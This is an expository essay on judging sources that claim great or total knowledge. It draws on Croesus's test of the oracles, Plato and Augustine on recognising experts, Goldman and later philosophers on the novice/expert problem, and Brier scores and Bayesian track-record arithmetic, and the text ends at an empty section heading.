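# How to judge a source that claims to know everything

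## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Judging a source that claims to know everything is a problem about testimony. The question is how someone with limited knowledge can find out whether a source knows far more than they do. In religion and philosophy, the claimants were gods, prophets and sages. Meteorologists and statisticians later studied a more limited version of the problem, how to grade weather forecasters, and most of the exact vocabulary comes from them. The source is whoever or whatever makes the claims, and can be a person, an oracle or an AI model. A source that gives advice is also called an adviser. The judge is whoever must decide how much to believe the source. A judge can grade an answer directly only by already knowing the correct one, which is when the source's answer is least useful.

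The Greek historian Herodotus tells a story about one of the oldest attempts to settle such a claim by experiment. It appears in *Herodotus, Selections, Part I*, a modern translation from his first book.

### Croesus and the seven oracles

Croesus ruled Lydia, in what is now western Turkey, in the sixth century BC. Cyrus of Persia had just overthrown a neighbouring king, and Croesus wanted to know whether to attack before the Persians grew stronger. Before asking the oracles that question, he tested seven of them, six Greek and one in Libya. He told his messengers to count the days from their departure, ask each oracle on the hundredth day what Croesus was doing, and bring back the answers in writing. On that day, Croesus cut up a tortoise and a lamb and boiled them together in a bronze cauldron with a bronze lid.

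At Delphi the Pythia, the priestess who spoke for the god Apollo, began by boasting that she knew the number of the grains of sand and the measure of the sea. Then she described the smell of a tortoise cooking with lamb, with bronze below and bronze above. Croesus accepted Delphi immediately. He decided that the shrine of the hero Amphiaraus had passed too, although Herodotus could not discover what answer it gave. Nobody recorded what the other five oracles said.

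After sending enormous gifts, Croesus asked both shrines whether he should march on Persia. Both replied that if he did, he would destroy a great empire, and advised him to find the strongest of the Greeks and ally with them. Overjoyed, he then asked Delphi how long his monarchy would last. The Pythia told him to flee when a mule became king of the Medes, which he took to mean never. He went to war and lost, and Cyrus took his capital after a fourteen-day siege. Croesus, now a captive, sent his chains to Delphi and asked whether the god made a habit of deceiving people who treated him well. The Pythia answered that he should have asked whose empire she meant. The mule was Cyrus, whose Median mother was of higher birth than his Persian father. Croesus conceded that the mistake was his.

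This experiment is better than it looks. Croesus had cooked the meal himself, so he could check the replies without knowing anything about divination. This avoided the problem, later raised by Plato, that only an expert can recognise an expert. According to A. D. Godley's translation, Herodotus (1920), he chose the dish after the messengers had left, so they could not leak it. Every shrine faced the question on the same day, so none could copy another's reply. If Croesus had asked a yes-or-no question, seven oracles guessing at random would have had a 127 in 128 chance of producing at least one correct answer. A tortoise stewed with lamb is very unlikely to be guessed by luck, even in seven tries. But one correct answer is still a short record, and how many are enough is a statistical question.

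The trouble was that Croesus tested the oracle on a different kind of question from the one he cared about. His messengers asked about something happening at that moment, but he then wanted to know how a war would end. An oracle that can perceive a distant kitchen may not be able to foresee a battle. Its correct answer about the tortoise also didn't confirm its boast about the sand, which nobody could check.

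Croesus also changed his standard for what counted as an answer. In the test, a reply had to name a particular dish to pass. The reply about the war would come true whichever side collapsed. It could hardly be wrong unless the war ended in a draw, so it gave almost no information about who would win. Two shrines gave the same reply, but that didn't make it any clearer. How much of this was Croesus's fault is debatable. Arieti, in *Inquiries to Delphi and to Amphiaraus*, a commentary on these chapters, grants that the prophecy is ambiguous on its own but holds that, next to the advice about finding allies, it plainly suggests the fall of Persia. If so, the Pythia's defence is weaker than Croesus allowed, and his complaint about deceit deserved a better reply.

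### Omniscience, competence and sincerity

The Pythia's boast comes close to a claim of omniscience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience and Divine Foreknowledge* defines omniscience as "having knowledge of everything" and adds that many philosophers reserve it for a divine being, while Jains attribute it to some human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omniscience* gives the standard definition, that a being is omniscient if it knows every true proposition. Some philosophers add that the being must also know which propositions are false. The standard definition already requires this, because if a proposition is false, it is true that it is false. Others add that the being must have no false beliefs, which also follows from the standard definition so long as nobody can believe the denial of something they know.

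Infallibility is distinct from omniscience. An infallible being cannot hold a false belief, but it may hold very few beliefs. For example, a being would be infallible but far from omniscient if its only beliefs were about sums below a hundred and it could not get them wrong.

Philosophers disagree about how much "everything" covers, especially whether it includes the future. Much of the argument concerns free will. If God already knows what Jones will do tomorrow, can Jones do otherwise? Several thinkers discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy respond by narrowing what omniscience covers. Peter Geach held that there is no future to know beyond present trends and tendencies, and Richard Swinburne does not require an omniscient being to know future free actions. A god who was omniscient in Geach's sense would have known about Croesus's tortoise but might not have known who would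 win his war. So even a true claim to know everything can leave out the one thing the judge wants to ask about, depending on what the claimant means by it.

A judge can assess a source's knowledge only through its answers. For the judge's purposes, omniscience therefore means being right about every question, or about every question within a domain if the claim covers only one subject. No finite number of correct answers can prove such a claim, but a single wrong answer refutes it, provided the judge has the ground truth (the correct answer, however it was established) and can see that the source's answer is wrong.

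Most real sources claim only to know more than the judge about a particular subject, such as tax law, chess, or the weather. That claim can be true even if the source makes many mistakes, so one wrong answer does not refute it, and knowing more about one subject implies little about the next. Croesus, for example, only needed an oracle that was good on wars with Persia, but he tested the oracles on something else.

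Afterwards, he suspected that Apollo had foreseen the defeat and misled him, which is a charge of insincerity rather than ignorance. A source is competent to the extent that its beliefs are true, and sincere to the extent that it says what it believes. The WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a website that meteorologists maintain as a guide to checking forecasts, describes a version of this distinction from the meteorologist Allan Murphy. He called a forecast "consistent" when it matches the forecaster's own best judgement, and said it had high "quality" when it matches what happened. A forecast can have either without the other, so a forecaster who honestly reports a mistaken judgement is consistent but wrong.

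A judge who looks only at answers can't tell competence and sincerity apart. A false answer may come from an omniscient liar. A true answer on a test is good evidence that the source knew, but much poorer evidence that it will be honest later, because a source with no reason to mislead a king about his lunch may still have every reason to mislead him about a war. The Delphic reply shows that a source can also mislead without saying anything false, which counting true and false answers won't detect.

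### Certifying, ranking, accepting

Croesus also treated three tasks as one, though they call for different evidence. He ranked seven oracles by comparing them and picking the best. He then treated the winners as reliable, which is a matter of certifying them, or establishing how often a source is right in a given domain. Finally, he accepted a particular claim when he staked his kingdom on one sentence. Statisticians already separate ranking from certifying. In a chapter on checking weather forecasts, Thorarinsdottir distinguishes tools suited to ranking competing forecasters from tools that help explain how a single method performs.

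A ranking of seven oracles can be correct even if all seven are poor guides. Certifying a source requires testing it on questions that resemble the ones the judge will later ask, and on enough of them to give a stable figure. Even an excellent certificate does not settle whether to accept a particular claim, because the certificate is an average over many questions.

An invented year of yes-or-no rain forecasts on the WMO site shows the size of that gap. The simplest measure of a source is its accuracy, the share of its answers that are true. The forecaster was right on 304 of the 365 days, an accuracy of 83%, but its forecasts of rain were less reliable than its forecasts of no rain. It announced rain 120 times and was right on 82 of those days, or 68%. Of its 245 announcements of no rain, 222 were right, or 91%. If this forecaster now announces rain for tomorrow, 68% is therefore a better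 estimate than 83% of the chance that the claim is true.

Accuracy is also easy to inflate when one outcome is common. It stayed dry on 260 days of that invented year, so someone who said "no rain" every morning would have scored 71%, only twelve percentage points below the forecaster.

### Scoring a source that gives probabilities

Many sources give a probability, such as 70%, instead of a yes or no. A single outcome cannot make a 70% statement right or wrong, so the judge has to look at many such statements together. Taken together, they can be good or bad in two different ways.

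Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives the usual illustration: of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30%, about 30% occur in the long run. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate what happens from what does not. (Forecasters divide this second idea further, into resolution, refinement and discrimination proper, but the one word will do here.)

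A source can have perfect calibration and no discrimination. If it rains in a town on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but she knows nothing about any particular day that she couldn't get from an almanac. A second forecaster, who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one, is also perfectly calibrated, and he is omniscient within this one subject.

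The Brier score tells them apart. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. The forecaster who always says 30% has a gap of 0.7 on each of the 30 wet days, which squares to 0.49, and a gap of 0.3 on each of the 70 dry days, which squares to 0.09:

(30 × 0.49 + 70 × 0.09) / 100 = (14.7 + 6.3) / 100 = 0.21

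The forecaster who is always right has no gaps, and his score is 0.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022), a paper on how to test and improve forecasters, explains why calibration misses a difference this large. Foster and Hart group all the days that received the same forecast into one bin and treat the forecast as the bin's label. The calibration score is the average squared distance between each bin's label and the actual frequency of rain in that bin. The refinement score is the average variance inside the bins, and it is low when each bin holds days that turned out alike. The Brier score is the sum of the two. Sorting the days well takes knowledge of the weather, while correcting the labels only takes keeping records. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be tested with the Brier score and not calibration alone.

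Some more forecasters for the same town, with scores worked out from these definitions, show how the parts move:

| What the forecaster says | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 100% before wet days, 0% before dry days | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% on 40 days (24 of them wet), 10% on the other 60 (6 wet) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 75% before wet days, 25% before dry days | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
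| 0% every day | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0% before wet days, 100% before dry days | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The forecaster in the last row is wrong every day and has the worst possible Brier score, but her sorting is flawless. A judge who noticed the pattern could reverse everything she said and have a perfect forecast. Someone facing a competent and reliably insincere source is in roughly the same position. The difficulty in practice is that a source may not be insincere every time.

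The scores in the original paper, *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), are twice as large as the ones used here because Brier added the squared gap for no rain to the squared gap for rain. In his example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and a constant forecast of 30% scored 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so the forecaster could tell rainy occasions from dry ones fairly well.

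Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, was worried about sincerity as well as skill. Under a badly chosen scoring scheme, he complained, forecasters do better by "playing the system" than by saying what they think. Suppose the penalty were the plain gap, without squaring. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 20% expects an average penalty of 0.32 if she says so and only 0.20 if she says 0%. Squaring removes the temptation. If she believes the probability is p and announces q, her expected penalty is

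p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call any rule with this property proper. It makes honesty the best policy for a source that wants a good score and wants nothing else, so it would have been no help to Croesus if Apollo had other plans for him.

A Brier score also needs a point of comparison. If each day's rain in the town were an independent 30% chance, 0.21 would be the best long-run score possible for a forecaster who could not see the future, and the woman who always says 30% would know all there was to know. A god with only Geach's kind of omniscience would do no better. In a town where it rained every Monday and Tuesday and hardly ever on other days, 0.21 would be a poor score. Forecasters therefore also report skill, which is accuracy relative to a simple reference such as the long-run average.

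Brier's rule is one of many proper rules, and each kind of decision that people base on forecasts generates its own. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) shows that good calibration under Brier's rule carries over to every other proper rule whose penalties are bounded. Comparisons of refinement may not, and the paper gives an example of two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other under Brier's rule but worse under a different proper rule. Which of two sources is better can therefore depend on what the judge uses them for. A source that is always certain and always right comes first under all of these rules, so only the order of imperfect sources can change.

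## The argument that only an expert can recognise an expert

Croesus could check the oracles' replies because he had cooked the meal himself. A patient usually can't check a doctor's diagnosis this way, because he goes to her to find out what is wrong with him. Plato's dialogue *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) contains an argument that only another doctor can tell a good doctor from a quack.

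### Socrates on doctors and quacks

The argument comes up in a conversation about temperance, the Greek virtue of self-control and good sense. Critias, an Athenian aristocrat, has defined it as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of knowledge itself and of the lack of it. Socrates asks whether someone who had this knowledge and no other could catch a fake doctor. His reasoning comes to this:

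1. What makes someone a doctor, and not an expert in something else, is knowledge of health and disease.
2. So to find out whether someone is a doctor, one has to examine what he says and does about health and disease.
3. That means judging whether what he says is true and whether what he does is right.
4. Nobody can judge either without knowing medicine.
5. So only a doctor can tell a real doctor from someone who pretends to be one, or wrongly thinks he is.

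Socrates draws the same conclusion about every other craft. He then describes what people would have gained if temperance had let them test each other's claims. Rulers could have given every task to someone who understood it, and households and states would have run without error. He is arguing against the idea of an all-purpose examiner, a person with no particular expertise who can still tell those who know from those who don't. Anyone judging a source that claims to know everything is trying to do roughly the same job.

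The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which doesn't distinguish judging a treatment in advance from judging it by its results. A patient with a fever can't work out beforehand whether a treatment is the right one, but a week later he can say whether the fever has gone. Socrates includes what the doctor does among the things to examine, and people who know no medicine can often see the results of what doctors do. Fevers also go away by themselves, so one recovery proves little, but many recoveries are evidence if people who saw no doctor did worse.

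Premise 2 is also too narrow, because it only allows evidence about health and disease. Even if the patient knows no medicine, he can find out who trained the doctor, whether she profits from the medicines she prescribes, and whether other doctors take their own children to her.

A defender of Socrates can reply that he was asking who can judge a doctor from an understanding of medicine, not who can make a well-founded guess. It is hard to deny that only another doctor can judge in that way. But a novice who can't assess expert reasoning directly can still have evidence about who the experts are, and that is all he needs to choose a doctor sensibly.

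Socrates also overestimates how well fellow craftsmen can judge each other. A doctor who examines another doctor compares the answers with his own, so the examination works only if his own answers are good. Two phrenologists, who believe that the shape of a skull reveals a person's character, could approve all of each other's answers, and both would think that an expert had examined them. If only an expert can recognise an expert, the judge needs some way of knowing that he is one himself.

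### Fools, wise men and a dying king

Augustine posed a harder version of the problem in *On the Profit of Believing*. He defined a wise man as someone who knows God and human nature and lives accordingly, and he counted everyone else as a fool, however clever. Many people claim to be wise but contradict one another, so at least some of them are wrong, and a fool who wants guidance has to choose among them.

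Augustine thought that no sign could help the fool choose, because a sign is useful only to someone who already knows what it is a sign of. A man can know gold and silver by sight without owning any, but the mind can see wisdom only by having it. So a fool has never seen wisdom and won't recognise it in anybody else.

People often recognise skills they don't have. This contradicts the argument, which implies that outward signs are as useless to the novice as direct examination. If someone who speaks no Japanese watches a stranger in Tokyo ask for directions and then walk straight to the station, she can be fairly confident that he speaks Japanese. She needs an effect of his knowledge that she can observe for herself.

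Augustine seems to have accepted something like this. He concludes only that a fool can't find a wise man "by most sure knowledge", which leaves room for less certain ways. A few pages later he suggests miracles, which he says were needed because fools use their eyes much more readily than their minds. Miracles would lead people to accept an authority, the authority would reform their lives, and then they would be fit to reason for themselves.

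A man who heals the blind by a miracle has an extraordinary power, but it doesn't follow that he is right about how to live. Croesus made this kind of inference when he trusted the Delphic oracle about a war because it had correctly said he was boiling a tortoise. A believer can answer that only God grants such powers and would not grant them to a liar, but a fool is in no position to know that either.

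John Wentworth's essay *What Money Cannot Buy* (2020) applies the old problem to wealth. One of his examples is Louis XV of France, who died of smallpox in 1774. That same year, an English farmer protected his family by infecting them with cowpox, a much milder disease. The king could have afforded any treatment in the world, but he would have had to pick out the one that worked from everything healers were selling. Wentworth's later essay *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* makes the same point about the billionaire Jeff Bezos and cancer. Somebody may know how to turn a billion dollars into a cure within five years, but Bezos could not tell that person from the thousands of others who claim to know, some of whom sincerely believe it. Wentworth concludes that "when non-experts cannot distinguish true expertise from noise, money cannot buy expertise".

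That conclusion depends on the word "when", and Louis XV had better evidence than the example suggests. Hardly anyone knew about cowpox, but the French had been arguing for decades about inoculation, the older practice of deliberately giving people a usually mild case of smallpox. Hektoen International (2021), a journal of medical humanities, describes how Voltaire argued for inoculation to readers who knew no medicine. He claimed that at least sixty of every hundred people catch smallpox, that at least twenty of those die and another twenty are scarred for life, and that inoculation in England and Turkey kills no one unless they are already frail or dying.

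*Fire with Fire*, a history of inoculation, describes how Louis XV's cousin, the Duke of Orléans, decided in 1756 to have his son and daughter inoculated. Théodore Tronchin came from Geneva to inoculate them. The duke asked Louis for permission, but Louis would neither give nor refuse it.

Voltaire's figures needed checking, because he was campaigning for inoculation and exaggerated its benefits. He also concluded that smallpox kills or disfigures a fifth of humankind, when his own numbers make it two-fifths. A careful king would have asked whether doctors inoculated only healthy people, who were more likely to survive anyway. A reader with some skill in weighing evidence could spot such problems without knowing medicine. So Louis's ignorance of medicine doesn't fully explain why he missed the best protection then available.

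The cancer example is stronger. Patients and their families would soon recognise a cure that worked, but Bezos has to choose whom to fund before a cure exists, whereas a king could look at the results of smallpox inoculation before deciding. Bezos could offer a prize for a cure, but somebody would still have to fund the research first, and that person would face the same choice.

### Evidence that a novice can use

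The standard reply to Plato is by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagined a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and must decide which is more credible, with no prospect of becoming an expert herself. He was responding to John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman agreed that the novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but argued that she may have her own reasons to think the expert has good ones.

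Goldman's main tool is a distinction between esoteric and exoteric statements. A statement is esoteric for people who can't tell from their own knowledge whether it is true, and exoteric for people who can. The same statement can be esoteric for one person and exoteric for another, or change over time. Goldman's example is the claim that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to see whether it is. If someone keeps making claims like this while they are esoteric, and keeps turning out to be right, a novice can infer that this person has some way of knowing that most people lack, even if she never learns what it is. Premise 4 of Plato's argument fails here, because the novice does judge whether the expert spoke truly, though she has to wait to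 do so.

The claim about Santa Fe is false, and a reader who knows a little astronomy can work that out. A solar eclipse happens only at new moon. The predicted date falls 1,311 lunar months and about two weeks after the eclipse of 8 April 2024, so the moon will be nearly full. The error doesn't affect Goldman's argument, which only requires a question that time will settle. But it shows that there are many stages between novice and expert, since someone can know enough to reject a bad prediction without knowing how to make an accurate one.

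As with eclipses, non-experts can check whether a repair worked. Most people can't say what would fix a broken air-conditioning system, but they can feel whether the room gets cooler. Repeated success at this kind of task is also unlikely to be luck, because there are so many ways to get it wrong; a doctor, for example, has to pick the right medicine from tens of thousands.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might help the novice choose. Each requires something from her:

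| Evidence | What the novice has to be able to do |
|---|---|
| The arguments the two experts give | Follow the exchange well enough to notice which objections go unanswered, and not mistake polish for knowledge |
| Agreement from other experts | Find out who the other experts are, and whether they would have noticed if the first one was wrong |
| Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and other credentials | Know whose appraisals are worth having |
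| Interests and biases | Find out what each expert stands to gain, and judge how much that distorts their views |
| Track records | Find out what each expert said beforehand, and see what happened |

Goldman doesn't expect the novice to decide which premises in the experts' arguments are true. He suggests that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, this is some sign the first knows more. He trusts fluency much less, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

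Evidence about a source's interests is often the easiest to get. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference is a good reason for someone who can't assess the trials to be more cautious about company-sponsored ones. It doesn't prove that company money distorted the conclusions, since companies may choose to study their more promising drugs.

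Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, though novices often can't get them. A juror who hears two expert witnesses, for example, can't leave the court to look up how often each has been right. Overall, Goldman thinks novices can sometimes identify experts, but that their situation is often daunting.

Two of the five kinds of evidence, agreement and appraisal, are especially weak for judging a source that claims to know everything. Both depend on other people who know the subject well enough to check. If a source knew far more than any human expert, the experts could confirm what it said about things they already knew, but they would be novices about the rest.

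### Does using the evidence take expertise?

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that Goldman's list brings back the difficulty it was supposed to avoid. Philosophers call it "epistemic trespassing" when an expert in one field judges a question in another, as when a virologist decides whether lockdowns are worth their economic cost. They regard such judgements as unreliable. Levy objects that a novice who uses the list to settle a dispute between experts is doing much the same thing without even the virologist's training.

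Levy argues that a well-prepared debater will outshine a genuine expert who debates badly, so unanswered objections may only show who prepared better. To use appraisals of the experts, a novice has to decide which appraisers to trust. People with good credentials appear on both sides of long disputes. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of the people who manufactured doubt about climate science. Climate sceptics also accuse mainstream scientists of having interests of their own, since many depend on grants. Levy doesn't think the two sides are equally compromised, but he thinks a novice who is seriously unsure will find it difficult or impossible to establish for herself that they aren't.

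His more interesting objection, to using agreement, is that novices can't tell how much scientists should rely on each other. Scientists have to rely on colleagues all the time, but novices tend to find heavy reliance suspicious because they assume that good scientists think for themselves. A biologist may accept the theory of evolution partly on trust and give up ideas of her own that conflict with it, and she would be a worse biologist if she didn't. How much reliance is healthy varies by field, so only someone who knows climate science can assess a sceptic's charge of groupthink against climate scientists.

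Levy thinks track records, even a mechanic's, are harder to interpret than Goldman suggests. If the new brake pads work, that shows the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In public policy, experts may disagree about what happened even after the event. One study estimated that the 2008 recession led to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in richer countries, while other evidence indicates that overall death rates tend to fall in recessions. A novice can't judge a prediction about a recession's effect on health if the specialists can't agree on what the effect was.

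Levy concludes that people use evidence of this kind to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the universities will trust a professor they appoint. Someone who trusts other institutions will trust the people those institutions recommend, and may be just as careful about it. Both can apply the same list conscientiously and still reach opposite conclusions, and neither can use the list to work out whose initial trust was misplaced. Levy therefore has little advice for novices except to "trust well". He would focus on improving their surroundings, for example by making genuine experts more visible than charlatans.

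Levy is largely right about the disputes he discusses, but they are a biased sample because they are long-running controversies, where the easy evidence has already run out. He grants that anyone can understand some track records, and that disputes with such records tend not to last because people use the record and move on. This concession is bigger than he makes it sound. A woman who writes down an astronomer's predictions and sees the eclipses arrive on time bases her trust on what she has seen, rather than extending her trust in some university to a new person. Such a record can therefore give people a reason for trust that they didn't have before, at least in some domains.

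Johnny Brennan is somewhat more hopeful than Levy. His paper *Can Novices Trust Themselves to Choose Trustworthy Experts?* (2020) offers reasons for what its subtitle calls "reserved" optimism. According to Levy, Brennan wants novices to watch how they choose experts so that they can learn to choose better. Brennan knows that this has limits. He regards William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change, as a trespasser in climate science, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy thinks the case is even harder than Brennan realises, because climate science needs physicists, so being a physicist doesn't make Happer an outsider.

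Brennan's advice helps with one kind of mistake. A novice who examines her own habits may notice that she believes Happer because she dislikes carbon taxes. This removes a bad reason for believing him, but it gives her no new information about whether he is right.

### When experts vouch for experts

Thomas Grundmann doubts most of the usual tests but still thinks that laypeople can identify experts. In another paper, *Experts*, he points out that track records help mainly in subjects where experts make predictions, which excludes history, mathematics and philosophy. He gives little weight to debating skill, since a quack may debate better than a doctor, or to teaching skill, since people have successfully taught astrology and alchemy. People can also keep a good reputation after their judgement gets worse. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist before he disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

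Judging people by their arguments can also mean rejecting an excellent source. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan found correct solutions to many difficult problems without having proofs of them, so a judge who insisted on hearing his reasons would have turned him away.

Agreement among experts is the one test on Grundmann's list that works in every subject, but he sees that it is circular, because a layperson can't ask whether the experts agree until she knows who they are. His solution is to start from science as an institution. When science works properly, it selects people for training and talent, makes them compete, stays open to different views, and rewards critical thinking. A layperson can therefore treat members of the scientific community as at least minimally competent and follow any large consensus among them. Both steps are provisional, and she should stop deferring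 if she learns, perhaps from journalists, that the selection has gone wrong, as it did with Nazi race theory and with Lysenko's biology in the Soviet Union.

But how does she know that science usually selects good people? Grundmann thinks laypeople are probably aware of this. If they know it only because scientists say so, though, the argument is still circular. A better answer is that parts of science produce results anyone can see. Eclipses come when astronomers say they will, aircraft stay in the air, and smallpox is gone. Grundmann gives track records only marginal value as a way for laypeople to identify experts, but his trust in the institution seems to depend on them. Track records also don't support all of science equally, since the success of astronomers is weak evidence that nutrition researchers choose their colleagues well.

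The general problem is a regress. If a novice trusts one expert because another vouches for him, she needs a reason to trust the second expert. The chain of vouching can go on forever, return to where it started, or end with someone whose competence she can check herself. Goldman relies on the third possibility, in which the novice verifies a few experts from their records. Those experts then train and appraise others, so she can also trust many people whose records she will never see.

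An endorsement becomes less reliable as it passes along a chain of experts. If a competent expert who endorses someone is right nine times in ten, the chance that everyone in a chain of five endorsements is competent is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The novice can do better if several chains lead to the same person, but only if the endorsers didn't copy each other.

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes "cognitive islands", domains in which it takes an expert to identify an expert. Nguyen counts a domain as an island only if novices have no test of their own for expertise in it and it has no link to another domain where they do have one.

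Outsiders can judge medicine because they can see whether patients recover or die. Particle physics is harder to judge, since very few people can check a claim about quarks. But physicists share much of their mathematics and training with people who build machines that visibly work, so outsiders have some indirect evidence. Morality and art are much harder to judge from outside. If a critic says that a painting is great, or a sage says that a war is just, there may never be a time when everyone can see whether it was true. The same is probably true of Augustine's wisdom, unless miracles count as evidence.

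Nguyen thinks that people on an island have some resources for finding experts, but he warns about a trap he calls a runaway echo chamber. Suppose a man's taste in music is slightly bad and he wants a teacher. He judges the candidates by his own taste and picks one whose taste is bad in the same way. The lessons make his taste worse, and he then uses it to choose the next teacher. He can do all of this carefully and in good faith, because he has only his own taste to judge teachers by.

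Plato was right that only an expert can recognise an expert in the case of cognitive islands, but wrong about medicine, his own example. Whether a novice can recognise an expert depends on whether the domain produces results the novice can see, or has a reliable link to one that does. It also depends on the novice's time and knowledge. Someone who can wait a year may easily answer a question that someone who has to decide today can't, and knowing a little about lunar months or death rates can help.

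A source that claims to know everything will answer questions about eclipses, which a patient judge can check, and questions about justice, which the judge may never be able to check. Its success with eclipses is evidence that it is right about justice only if whatever makes it right about eclipses also makes it right about justice. People who believe in an all-knowing god have a reason to expect this, since they think all of the god's answers come from the same perfect knowledge. With any other source, the judge has to test this connection separately.

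## What a record of correct answers shows

Suppose a source has answered every test question correctly, and the judge is sure of the correct answers. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which this should raise the judge's confidence that the source is never wrong. The judge starts with odds between two hypotheses about the source. After each answer, the judge multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that answer under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

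### Never wrong, or almost never wrong

Compare the hypothesis that a source is never wrong with the hypothesis that it is right 99% of the time. A correct answer has a probability of 1 if the source is never wrong and 0.99 if it is right 99% of the time, so each one multiplies the odds by 1/0.99, or about 1.01. If the answers are independent, then after n correct answers

new odds = old odds × (1/0.99)ⁿ

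It takes 69 correct answers to double the odds that a source is never wrong, and about 459 to multiply them by 100. A judge who began at a million to one against would need 1,375 correct answers to reach even odds. One wrong answer would reduce the odds to zero.

Someone who guesses at yes-or-no questions is right half the time, so each correct answer doubles the odds against guessing, and twenty in a row multiply them by about a million. A short record of correct answers can therefore show that a source knows something, but it gives very little evidence about whether the source ever makes mistakes.

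The figure of 99% was also arbitrary. If the alternative is a source that is right 99.9% of the time, those 1,375 correct answers multiply the odds by only about four, and multiplying them by a million takes about 13,800. If the alternative is a source that makes one mistake in a million answers, the 1,375 answers raise the odds by only about a seventh of one per cent. In general, n correct answers are almost no evidence against error rates far below 1 in n. Some error rates are that low however long the record is, so no finite record can establish omniscience. A judge can still become convinced of it, but only if they had largely ruled out rare mistakes before the test began. They might already have believed, for example, that only a god could answer such questions and that gods don't make mistakes.

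### How many questions a certificate takes

A judge who wants to certify a source needs an upper limit on its error rate. If the error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a source makes no errors in n independent trials, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 1 in 100 after 300 correct answers and 1 in 1,000 after about 3,000. If one of those 3,000 answers is wrong, the limit rises to about 1 in 630, and the judge needs about 4,700 answers in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back to 1 in 1,000.

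If the source's error rate were 1 in 1,000 or worse, a test of 3,000 questions would catch at least one mistake at least 95% of the time. The 95% is the test's detection rate, not the probability that the source is good enough. That probability also depends on what the judge had reason to believe before the test.

The trials have to be independent, which can be hard to arrange. If a source does 3,000 additions by the same method, that is closer to one test than to 3,000. The same problem affects records of failure. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Some experts don't think this reveals a special weakness. AI capabilities tend to advance together, so several years of misses may be one large miss counted repeatedly.

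The difference between a source that is never wrong and one that is wrong once in 1,000 answers hardly matters to someone who asks one question a week, since they would get a wrong answer about once every nineteen years. A hospital that asks a million questions a year would get about 1,000 wrong answers. The difference also matters when many answers depend on each other. If a calculation has 1,000 steps and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the whole calculation is free of mistakes only 37% of the time. The difference matters a great deal when one mistake would be irreversible, although a ruler deciding whether to go to war would presumably still be happy with a source that was wrong only once in 1,000 answers.

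### One perfect record among 1,024 guessers

If 1,024 people each guess the results of ten fair coin tosses, on average one of them will get all ten right, because each has a 1 in 1,024 chance. A judge who meets only that person and doesn't know about the other 1,023 will be impressed.

If the judge picks someone in advance and that person calls ten coin tosses correctly, the odds that they have foresight rise by a factor of 1,024. The evidence is much weaker if the judge learns only that somebody in the crowd got all ten right. This was certain to happen if one person could foresee the tosses, but it had a 63% chance of happening even if everyone was guessing. It therefore raises the odds that the crowd contains a seer by a factor of only 1/0.63, or about 1.6. The judge can easily get stronger evidence by asking the winner to call ten more tosses, because a lucky guesser has only a 1 in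 1,024 chance of getting all ten right again.

Suppose a swindler writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share price will rise this week and the other half that it will fall. The next week, he writes only to the people who got the correct prediction, and splits them in half again. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct predictions in a row and doesn't know about the other letters.

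Honest success stories can also leave out how many people tried. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a developer at the forecasting company Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. If the bets are fair, the chance of multiplying your money that much is at most about 1 in 55,000 with any strategy. But if a million people tried, as many as 18 could be expected to succeed by luck.

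Luck is a poor explanation for a profit made from many small bets, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, published in July 2026, points out that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets every week. A judge would learn more from the number of bets and the share of the money staked on each than from the size of the profit.

### When early luck spreads

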